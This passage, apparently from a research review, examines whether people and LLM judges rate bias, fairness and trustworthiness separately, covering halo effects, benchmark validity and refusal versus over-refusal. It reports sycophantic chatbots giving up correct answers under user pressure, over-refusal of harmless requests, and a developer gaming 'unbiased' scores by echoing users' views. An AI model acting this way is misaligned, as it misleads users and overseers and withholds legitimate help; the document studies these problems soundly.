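Later research looked at how people use confident answers as well as how they rate them. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), cited by Lau and colleagues, found that language models express too much confidence in several languages and that people rely on them too much as a result. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Morabito and colleagues, studied the gap between what language models know and what people think the models know. These findings suggest that studies of trustworthiness should watch for overconfidence, but they don't show whether a confident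 tone also makes a system seem fairer or less biased.

### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that changed bias, outcome fairness and reliability independently and measured all three ratings, though one may exist. Several studies include parts of this design. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), crowdworkers learned whether an algorithm had passed or failed them on a qualification test. The researchers separately varied whether the algorithm's error rates were similar across demographic groups, and they measured perceived fairness. Passing or failing is a difference in how favourable the result is, which is not the same as how fair it is, since someone who fails a test may deserve to.

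*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people different visual explanations of biased models, then measured perceived bias and trust separately. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied the amount of correct but unhelpful detail accompanying a biased model's explanations, to see whether people would find the model fair and useful. Both designs could show how explanations affect ratings, but neither varied bias, fairness and reliability separately.

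The three properties are hard to change independently because they overlap. A biased or unreliable loan model, for example, will usually produce unfair outcomes too. One solution is to turn the earlier essay-marking example into a competition in which teachers correct every draft mark before it counts, so errors in the drafts can't affect the final marks. The software also awards ten prizes, using a rule that the researchers can change without changing the marks.

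| Property | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Draft marks are equally accurate for all groups | Draft marks are five points too low for second-language writers |
| Outcome fairness | The ten essays with the best final marks win prizes | The first ten essays submitted win prizes |
| Reliability | A repeat draft of the same essay differs by at most one point | A repeat draft can differ by 15 points in either direction |

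The researchers would choose the essays so that second-language writers won the same number of prizes under both rules. Awarding prizes by order of submission would then be unfair to the best writers without favouring either group. The differences between repeat drafts would be random, so they would make the software less reliable without introducing bias. A pilot study should check that participants notice each change and that the changes are about equally easy to notice.

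Combining the two versions of each property gives eight systems. If 100 people rated each system, each effect would be estimated by comparing 400 people with another 400, and the margin of error would be about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly half the margin in the study of AI interviewers. The table gives two sets of invented results, showing how many standard deviations each rating might fall when one property gets worse. Each cell lists the results for "unbiased", "fair outcome" and "trustworthy", in that order.

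| Property made worse | If one opinion lies behind all three ratings | If people make separate judgments with some halo |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.40 |
| Outcome fairness | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.30 |
| Reliability | 0.60, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.80 |

If all the ratings reflect one opinion, the numbers in every row have the same ratio, 4:4:3, even though some changes matter more than others. If participants judge each property separately, each change has its largest effect on the matching rating. Trustworthiness ratings may reasonably fall in all three rows, because freedom from bias and fair dealing are parts of trustworthiness. The effects of reliability on perceived bias and of biased drafts on the perceived fairness of the prizes are more telling, because participants who understood the scenario would have little reason to change either rating.

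The researchers could measure halo more directly by also asking participants to rate the clarity of the software's written feedback, which would be identical in all eight versions. Another group could see the same systems without any information about bias in the drafts. If people fill gaps in their information from a general impression, reliability should affect perceived bias more in that group. This comparison would test the explanation for the pattern that Goyal and colleagues reported, using a property the researchers control instead of participants' existing trust in AI.

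Participants should give all their ratings together, after they have seen the drafts, the final marks and the prizes. Each notion needs several questions, some worded favourably and some unfavourably, and the trustworthiness questions should not mention fairness or bias. The researchers should vary the order of the questions and have some participants rate only one notion, to check whether answering one set of questions affects the answers to the next. They should then repeat the experiment with a different task, such as a chatbot that gives advice on benefits, because people might separate the three notions when judging essay marks but not when judging a conversation.

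## Whether automated judges keep the criteria apart

OpenAI's test of political bias used a grader model that gave each reply five fault scores and an overall score. Separate scores like these are informative only if the judge distinguishes between the criteria. Researchers can test this more easily with LLM judges than with people, because one LLM can score thousands of texts repeatedly and under different instructions. Most tests so far, however, use criteria such as correctness and style. Only one of the studies below collected ratings of trustworthiness, with fairness as a part of it, and those were ratings of people, not AI systems. The other studies are relevant to perceived bias, fairness and trustworthiness only by analogy.

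### Scoring a whole rubric at once

An LLM judge usually receives a text and a list of criteria, called a rubric, and writes its scores one after another. Each score depends on everything the judge has already written, including earlier scores and often justifications for them, so a high score for correctness can raise the later score for style. Asking about each criterion in a separate request removes this influence, but a feature of the text, such as its length or confident tone, could still raise every score.

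The wording of the rubric can also make scores correlate. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a public chatbot-comparison site. For each question, a judge scored a model's answer against a fixed baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one response. The researchers told the judge not to mix the criteria, but the definitions of the criteria overlapped. According to the definitions of both correctness and conciseness, short answers typically score higher, and correctness included following the user's instructions about style and format. Even a judge that followed the rubric exactly would therefore have produced somewhat correlated scores.

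### Near-identical scores on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues first tested whether the overall verdict followed from the five criteria. They fitted a regression:

overall score = constant + sum of (weight × criterion score) + remainder

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the criterion scores. They measured adherence to the rubric as the share of variation in the overall score that the better version explains (R²). The table shows the share left unexplained. Two of the judges could reason at length before answering, and the researchers tested them with and without this reasoning.

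| Judge | Unexplained without reasoning | Unexplained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | Not tested |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

These figures probably exaggerate how far the judges departed from the rubric. The judges were also told to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. A judge that gave more weight to correctness for a maths problem and to style for a poem would be following instructions, but a regression with one set of weights could not fully explain that variation. In the runs without reasoning, the researchers also could not extract a score for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's judgments, and recorded these as "no preference".

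A judge can adhere to the rubric without keeping the criteria apart. For example, a judge that gave the same score for all five criteria and for the overall verdict would adhere perfectly but wouldn't distinguish between the criteria at all.

Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, and concluded that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. But the models they compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that often writes nonsense would get low scores for correctness, completeness and style from any competent judge. Without an independent measure of those qualities, the researchers can't tell how much of the correlation came from the judges and how much from real differences between the models.

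They also report a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 or more for most criteria, treating the questions as items. But with 500 questions, an average correlation of only 0.018 between questions is enough for an alpha of 0.90.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study using the same five criteria, found a less uniform pattern. It reports a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, which extracted three factors. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on one factor, which the researchers named "Quality". The loadings across all three factors imply correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 among these criteria. Safety was almost separate, with no loading above 0.18. Together, the three factors explained only 4.1% of the variation in safety, compared with 87% or more for correctness, completeness and style.

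The low communality does not prove that GPT-4o judged safety separately. Most of the questions probably raised no safety issue, and most models received nearly identical safety scores. The 96% of the variation in safety scores that is not shared with the other criteria could reflect a distinct assessment or be mostly noise, as with the PT-LLM-8's single fairness question.

Safety can look almost independent of general quality in single judgments but closely tied to it when whole models are ranked. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, the rank correlation between models' safety scores and their overall scores averaged 0.83 across four judges.

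*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) changed the judge's instructions instead of asking for separate scores. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The default criteria included helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, while an alternative set put factual and technical accuracy first. Switching to the alternative changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 26.9% of prompts. But rerunning the default instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the alternative changed 19.3%. Switching criteria therefore changed outcomes only about 6.7 percentage points more often than rerunning the same instructions did on average.

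We would expect this small effect if the judge had one general preference whatever the criteria, or if the more accurate answer was usually also the more helpful one. Yorke collected only overall verdicts, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The alternative instructions also dropped a step in which the judge wrote its own answer first, so the change in criteria may not account for all of the 6.7 points.

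### Halo in essay marks

Measuring halo in a judge requires separating it from real differences in the quality of the texts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, attempted this in an audit with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Twelve LLM judges each marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They marked every essay three times, each time giving separate marks from 0 to 200 for five competences in a single response.

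The audit fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competence. A residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one. If the model predicts 120 for an essay on each of two competences and the judge gives 160 on both, both residuals are +40. When a judge's residuals on different competences tend to rise and fall together across essays, an overall impression of each essay may be influencing the marks. The halo statistic is the average correlation between residuals over all ten pairs of competences.

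Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained human raters twice. In the planned comparison, the human raters had scored different essays, written in English, on different traits. In a follow-up, LLM judges and people scored the same two sets of English essays on the same traits.

| Comparison | Halo in LLM judges | Halo in human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, different essays | Mean 0.26 (range 0.15 to 0.49) | Pooled average 0.15 |
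| Follow-up, first English set | Median 0.19 (range 0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Follow-up, second English set | Median 0.37 (range 0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, the judges showed more halo than the human average by 0.116, just above the margin of 0.10 Sunkavalli had set in advance. In the follow-up, they showed less than the human average. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

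The follow-up may overstate the human raters' halo. Their halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human marks alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when the model also included the LLM judges. With eleven LLM judges and two people per essay, the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the LLM judges' marks. A teacher who thinks more highly of an essay than the LLM judges do will score above the prediction on every trait, and this will count as halo even if she assessed each trait separately. The planned comparison can't separate halo from differences between essays, languages and marking schemes, so neither comparison establishes whether people or LLM judges show more halo.

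### People and models rating trust

The evidence closest to the three notions suggests instead that language models separate qualities that people's ratings combine. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, wrote descriptions of a senior manager, a would-be business owner, the founder of a charity, a trip instructor and a babysitter. Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and the three traits varied independently. About 1,000 people and five language models read the descriptions, made a decision such as how much money to lend, and then completed a 17-item trustworthiness questionnaire. Its integrity items included the standard scale's two statements on fairness.

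The table shows the correlations between the questionnaire scores, averaged over the five scenarios. Two of the models were Gemini models whose versions varied between scenarios.

| Pair of ratings | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and benevolence | 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Competence and integrity | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 0.83 | 0.45 to 0.59 |

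The correlation between two ratings was lower for the model than for people in 72 of 75 comparisons, which covered five models, five scenarios and three pairs of ratings. Because the traits in the descriptions were independent, real differences between the described people can't explain the correlations. Lerman and Dover attribute the pattern in people's ratings to a strong halo effect.

Differences in leniency between participants could also explain part of the human pattern, because each participant rated only one described person. The model results came from repeated runs of the same model, which is more like asking one rater many times.

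The models' ratings also matched the descriptions much more closely than people's did. In the manager scenario, the published test statistics imply that describing the manager as competent or incompetent explained about 98% of the variation in GPT-5's competence ratings and about 36% in people's. The rest of the human variation could come from halo, leniency or careless reading. However, the models did not separate the traits completely. Their benevolence and integrity ratings still correlated at about 0.5, perhaps partly because the questions overlap. For example, a person who "would not knowingly do anything to harm others" is also likely to seem fair.

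These results are compatible with the high correlations on Arena-Hard Auto. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so a difference between models is unlikely to fully explain the different results. The tasks were also very different. Lerman and Dover's descriptions gave explicit information about each trait, and the traits were independent by design. On Arena-Hard Auto, the judge had to work out whether an answer was correct, and good answers were often good in several ways. A language model may therefore separate qualities when the text describes them separately but give them similar scores when it has to infer them from the same answer.

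Researchers could test this by writing answers in which correctness and style vary independently, for example by putting the same factual error into a polished version and a clumsy one. If a judge's scores for correctness and style still correlated strongly, the answers could not explain the correlation. To test the three notions directly, researchers could give LLM judges descriptions of the eight essay-marking systems proposed earlier and ask them to rate bias, fairness and trustworthiness separately.

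### One criterion at a time

A common recommendation is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate request. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six of the cheaper judges. The median halo statistic fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the most direct evidence for the remedy, but the test was small, and Sunkavalli added it after the planned analyses.

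Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately on Arena-Hard Auto. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same on each criterion, so the rank correlations between criteria must have too. Scoring the criteria together therefore can't be the main reason why models that rank high on one criterion also rank high on another. The cause could be real differences in quality, or features of the answers that influence the judge's scores on every criterion.

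Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether scores are more accurate when each criterion gets a separate request. Three inexpensive LLM judges scored nine sets of texts that people had already judged, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Each judge made about 5,000 judgments with separate requests and again with the whole rubric. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), accuracy was significantly higher with separate requests in two and with the whole rubric in two. In another 16 the difference was reliably less than five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive.

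Separate requests did change the scores, though, by more than ordinary randomness would explain. They disagreed with whole-rubric requests on 12% to 24% of judgments, depending on the judge. Repeating the whole-rubric requests unchanged on a sample of about a tenth of the texts changed only 7% to 14% of judgments. But separate requests did not bring the scores consistently closer to the human ones.

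Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human scores, not correlations between criteria, so their result is not evidence that separate requests fail to reduce halo. If the human scores contain halo, a judge that separates the criteria better could agree with them less. This might help explain why both significant gains for the whole rubric, of about six points each, came from the learners' essays, where people had scored six traits per essay. But the two judges that improved there also scored less harshly when given the whole rubric, which could explain the gains on its own.

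Judging each criterion in a separate request is cheap enough to be worth trying. It took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for each criterion either way. A developer who wants separate fairness and trustworthiness scores could run a few hundred answers through both separate and combined requests, then compare how strongly the two scores correlate under each method.

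### Correlated criteria that still affect decisions

Even when criteria usually agree, scoring them separately can be useful in the cases where they don't. An example comes from human experts rather than LLM judges. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants scored 70 reports from each of three AI research agents. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including accurate data, sound analysis and usable format. To be acceptable, a report needed an average of at least 2.5, no zeros, and a pass on at least 80% of a set of factual and technical checks. A report with a zero on one criterion would therefore be rejected even if it had perfect scores on the other four.

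The pattern of zeros differed between agents. OpenAI's o3 agent received 35 zeros, all in seven reports that failed all five criteria, so any one criterion would have identified those reports. Claude Opus 4.6 received 62 zeros across 29 reports, about two per report, and 22 were for inaccurate data. For those reports, the separate scores showed what had gone wrong. An LLM judge's fairness score could be useful in the same way even if it usually matched the trustworthiness score, as long as the cases where only the fairness score dropped reflected unfair answers and not noise.

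## What a collapse would mean for alignment benchmarks

Developers compare models using alignment benchmarks, standard tests meant to show whether a model behaves as people want, for example safely, honestly or without bias. Some benchmarks publish people's ratings under several headings. If the raters don't distinguish between the headings, the benchmark may be publishing one score several times. The argument runs as follows:

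1. A benchmark reports separate human-rated scores, for example for lack of bias, fairness and trustworthiness.
2. All the scores depend mainly on one factor, the raters' general approval of a model.
3. The separate scores therefore carry little more information than one score would.
4. They can't show a developer that a change has improved one property and damaged another.
5. Anything that raises approval, such as a more pleasing tone, can raise every score without improving the properties named in the headings.

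The argument holds only if approval explains differences between *models*, because a benchmark compares models. Most of the surveys described earlier correlated ratings across *people*, so they can't establish this.

### A benchmark with separate headings

Petrova and colleagues run HUMAINE, a benchmark of this kind. Each participant talks to two anonymous models at once, then picks the better one or declares a tie on four criteria: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity and adaptiveness, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety". Participants also pick an overall winner. The published results cover 28 models and 23,404 participants.

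The headings came from the pilot study, in which people rated 30 qualities. When the researchers fitted a model with five factors, some estimated correlations between factors were above 1, including 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate can when two factors are almost identical. The researchers concluded that people don't make many of the finer distinctions, and reduced the ratings to four scores. Trust and safety stood out more than the other factors, although it still correlated with general performance. The paper doesn't list which ratings went into which score, so readers can't tell whether people distinguished between trustworthiness, fairness and bias.

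The main results are evidence against a complete collapse. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall but rated the two models equal on trust, ethics and safety. Some rankings also differ between criteria. One of Mistral's models came 2nd for fluidity and 12th for trust, ethics and safety.

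Approval could still have a weaker influence on trust judgements. Someone who trusts one model slightly more because they like it may choose "tie", but could rate that model a point higher on a scale from 1 to 7. The many ties also leave less information for ranking the models on trust.

### How much information would be left

Suppose a benchmark scores models for fairness, trustworthiness and lack of bias, and each score has a loading of 0.9 on approval. Approval then explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in each score. If the scores have a reliability of 0.85, random error explains another 15%. That leaves only 4% for a separate judgment of the quality each score is meant to measure.

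Averaging the three scores makes approval even more dominant:

share due to approval = (3 × 0.9)² / ((3 × 0.9)² + 3 × 0.19) = 7.29 / 7.86 = 0.93

The average is thus 93% approval and about 6% random error, and the three separate judgments together make up less than 2%. (With loadings of 0.7, the share due to approval would be 74%.)

The average of all three scores would predict 91% of the variation in raters' actual opinions of the models' fairness, while the fairness score alone would predict 85%. Averaging adds some opinion unrelated to fairness but removes more random error. Designers of school tests use a similar comparison to decide whether to publish a sub-score.

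Trade-offs are harder still to see, because they show up as differences between scores. Two scores that each load 0.9 on approval correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If they are equally reliable and vary equally, the reliability of the difference between them is:

reliability of difference = (reliability of each score − correlation) / (1 − correlation) = (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.21

Random error therefore accounts for 79% of the variation in the gaps between models' fairness and trustworthiness scores. A developer who sees a model score higher for fairness than for trustworthiness should mostly ignore the gap.

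Suppose the developer of a chatbot that advises on benefits retrains it to help all groups equally, and the new version makes more mistakes. Users who judged fairness and trustworthiness separately would rate the new version higher on fairness and lower on trustworthiness. If users mostly report general approval, the improvement and the damage could cancel out, leaving all the scores about the same.

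If the random error comes from the raters, using four times as many would raise the reliability of the difference from 0.21 to 0.52, and using twenty times as many would raise it to 0.84. Detecting trade-offs despite a strong general factor therefore takes many more raters, but it is impossible only if the raters have no separate opinions at all.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are uncorrelated. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* points out that this does not follow from the usual definition of a true score. The assumption is doubtful when the same people give both ratings, since a passing bad mood could lower both. If the errors correlated at 0.4, the reliability of the difference would be 0.53, because part of the 0.81 would be shared error that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

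### Agreement and tone

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people approve of the more accurate version of a chatbot. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, two sycophantic versions, one mild and one strong, were told to support the user's views, and the baseline had no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. On general knowledge questions without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.3%.

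The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Their ratings of the sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly from those of the baseline. A benchmark built on these ratings would therefore have ranked the objective version below the baseline on all three scores, and hardly lowered the score of a version that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

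The instructions changed both how often the chatbot agreed and how warmly it wrote, so the experiment can't show which of the two affected the ratings. The accuracy figures and the ratings also come from different tasks. Participants discussed matters of opinion, so they had little chance to notice that the objective version was better at defending correct answers, and they may just have found it less respectful.

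Ratings of perceived bias may be even easier to improve without making a model less biased. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. A developer could therefore raise a model's "unbiased" score by making it lean towards whatever each user already believes.

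People may not mention whether an AI seems objective or unbiased unless they are asked. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a language model searched participants' written comments for remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased. It found them in 7% of comments on sycophantic AI and 8% of comments on non-sycophantic AI, which is not a significant difference.

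A friendlier manner can also lower approval. In *CompanionSim* (2026), chatbots that claimed to have a relationship with the user got lower ratings for likability, humanlikeness, and both emotional and cognitive trust. This supports the idea that one feature of a chatbot's manner can change several ratings at once.

The ratings don't always move by the same amount, though. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot's personality and found a medium-sized effect on perceived competence but no significant effect on trust. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because the effect on trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) and was as large as the effect on perceived benevolence, which the paper counts as significant.

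### Could one score be enough?

Even if scores on human-rated benchmarks mostly reflect approval, they could still be useful if approval predicts reliance. The evidence for that is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports earlier research finding that a warm manner nudges people to accept an AI's answers when they are very uncertain. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw a chatbot without changing its effect on them. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, participants who saw charts of a model's bias found the model less fair but apparently relied on its predictions more.

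Even if an approval score perfectly predicted how much people rely on a model, it wouldn't show whether they were right to rely on it. If an inaccurate model gets a high score, more people will act on its mistakes. The score is therefore useful for estimating harm, but misleading as evidence of alignment.

Another defence is that a total can be useful even if its parts don't measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. An alignment benchmark could likewise combine bias, fairness and trustworthiness into an index. But an index works only if someone has measured each part. If a nurse guessed all five signs from a general impression of the baby, the total would be no better than the impression. The defence is therefore a good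 answer to the complaint that a benchmark's parts correlate too weakly, but not to the suspicion that raters never assessed them separately.

The scores might also correlate because the properties themselves go together. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents plan long tasks on a computer, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely. If the fairest models on the market were also the most reliable, a buyer would lose little by looking at only one score. A developer would lose more, because training can improve one property without the other. *LPS-Bench* also found that capability alone did not make models safe, and that some models still acted on assumptions they hadn't checked.

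### Scores that track capability

Automatic benchmarks of behaviour have no human raters whose general impressions could affect the scores, but the scores can still share a common cause. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks mainly measured capability. They combined 12 capability tests into one score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. They warned that a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, and described some safety labels as examples of the jangle fallacy.

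Two of the benchmarks measured alignment with human preferences. Capability correlated at 0.62 with scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and at 0.79 with scores on MT-Bench, where language models grade the answers. So people's approval partly reflected capability, at least among models from 2024 and earlier.

How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its topic. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, where lower is better. This score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but the first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05. The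 Brier score correlated with language models' accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

Most bias benchmarks correlated weakly with capability. But Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation doesn't validate a benchmark, since a benchmark that measured nothing would also correlate weakly with capability. To find out whether bias benchmarks measure bias, researchers have to check whether the benchmarks' scores correlate with each other.

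### Whether bias benchmarks agree

Desai and colleagues made this comparison in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, and gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal". They excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or depended on the format of the answers. They then correlated the models' rankings on every pair of the remaining 48, adapting the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Because these correlations are across models rather than people, they can show whether two tests rank models similarly, but not whether users distinguish bias from fairness.

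Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. For bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that ranks well on one bias benchmark may rank badly on another.

Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as bias. One benchmark measures whether a model's decisions change with a person's race or gender, and another compares its moral judgments of male and female characters. A third gives higher scores to models that treat groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that always ignored group membership would do well on the first two and badly on the third. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are badly made.

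The design of a benchmark also affects its rankings more than the group it covers does. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias within the same benchmark were much more similar than rankings for gender bias in two different benchmarks, with average correlations differing by 0.72. Since no correlation can exceed 1, different benchmarks covering the same group correlated at 0.28 or less on average. Low gender bias on one benchmark therefore gives readers little reason to expect low gender bias on another.

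### Benchmarks that fit another label better

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks fit their labels. For each one, they took its average absolute correlation with a rival group of benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with its own group. A positive result means the benchmark correlates more strongly, on average, with the rival group.

| Benchmark | Own label | Rival label | Difference | 95% interval |
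|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| OR-Bench (over-refusal) | Over-refusal | Reasoning, knowledge or comprehension | −0.62 to −0.52 | Below 0 for all three |

The 0.15 for BBQ accuracy is a difference between two average correlations, not a correlation itself. For example, it would result if the accuracy scores correlated at 0.45 on average with reasoning benchmarks and at 0.30 with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.12 among models released before October 2024 and 0.18 among later ones, so old, weak models aren't responsible for it.

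An ambiguous BBQ question might ask "Who is strong?" after a passage that says only that Maria and John go to the gym. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The informative questions, whose passages give the answer, test ordinary reading comprehension, and the accuracy score averages both kinds of question.

Averaging scores on the informative and ambiguous questions may hide two opposite patterns. In Ren and colleagues' sample, more capable models did better on the informative questions, where the passage gave the answer (a correlation of 0.77), but tended to do worse on the ambiguous ones, where it didn't (−0.37). If that still holds, the link with reasoning comes mainly from the informative questions, and the ambiguous ones should be scored separately.

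The problem affects published safety results. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Those scores could improve because a model reasons better, even if it is no less biased.

DecodingTrust-Fair has a different problem, which is that a bad score could come from either prejudice or accurate information about an unequal society. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and the score depends on the gap between groups. If a model predicts a high income for 40% of the men and 25% of the women, the gap is 15 points. A model with more accurate information about real income inequalities may predict larger gaps and get a worse score, which would explain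 why the benchmark correlates negatively with tests of knowledge. Whether those predictions are unfair depends on the standard, as with the university model that reproduced the effects of past racism.

### Format and concept

Desai and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks correlate because they share a concept or because they share a format. They sorted benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers scored by an LLM judge. In a regression that predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, sharing a format had a weight of 0.275 and sharing a concept 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by an LLM judge and all others, the weights were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

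Format and concept overlap heavily in these data, which weakens what looks like strong evidence of method variance. An LLM judge scored every refusal benchmark except one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the benchmarks scored by an LLM judge are nearly the same set as the refusal benchmarks. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests, but a single benchmark can't establish a general rule. Reasoning and comprehension tests may also correlate because both depend on general ability, and the regression would attribute that correlation to their shared format. The comparison of gender and racial bias is cleaner evidence that design matters, because the same benchmarks covered both.

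### Refusal and over-refusal

One pair of concepts, refusal and over-refusal, separated well. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for refusing harmless ones. With both scored so that higher is better, they correlated at −0.42 on average. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

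A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests and zero for avoiding over-refusal. If models differed only in how cautious they were, the correlation between the two scores would be close to −1. The actual correlation is weaker, which suggests that models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although random error would weaken it too.

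Desai and colleagues also analyse single questions and find that refusal and over-refusal needed separate underlying traits more than any other pair of concepts. This is less informative, because their one-trait model can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. They mention reversing the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to deal with this, but not the scores for over-refusal. The result may therefore show only that the two scores are opposed.

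Pairing refusal benchmarks with over-refusal benchmarks is still a good model for other benchmarks. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks specifically to catch needless refusals, which refusal benchmarks miss. Developers who see both scores can tell when they have made a model safer at the expense of more needless refusals. Ratings based on general approval would hide that kind of trade-off.

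Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks regardless of their labels. They suggest subtracting the main dimension of the scores and repeating the analysis. The labels also partly reflect the researchers' own judgement, because many benchmark papers describe their aims vaguely. Behavioural benchmarks avoid the halo effect, but they can still measure capability or the format of the test instead of the property they are named after. When an LLM judge does the scoring, its failure to keep criteria apart can add to the problem.

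### What a benchmark maker should report

Readers need the correlations among all the scores, and the reliability of each score, to tell whether separate headings add anything. The correlations should show convergent and discriminant validity, as they should in a questionnaire. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same criteria to tests of language models. A benchmark with human ratings needs one correlation matrix across people who rated the same model and another across models. Both should include a quality that ought to be irrelevant, such as the layout of the answers. The matrix across models should also include a general capability score, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

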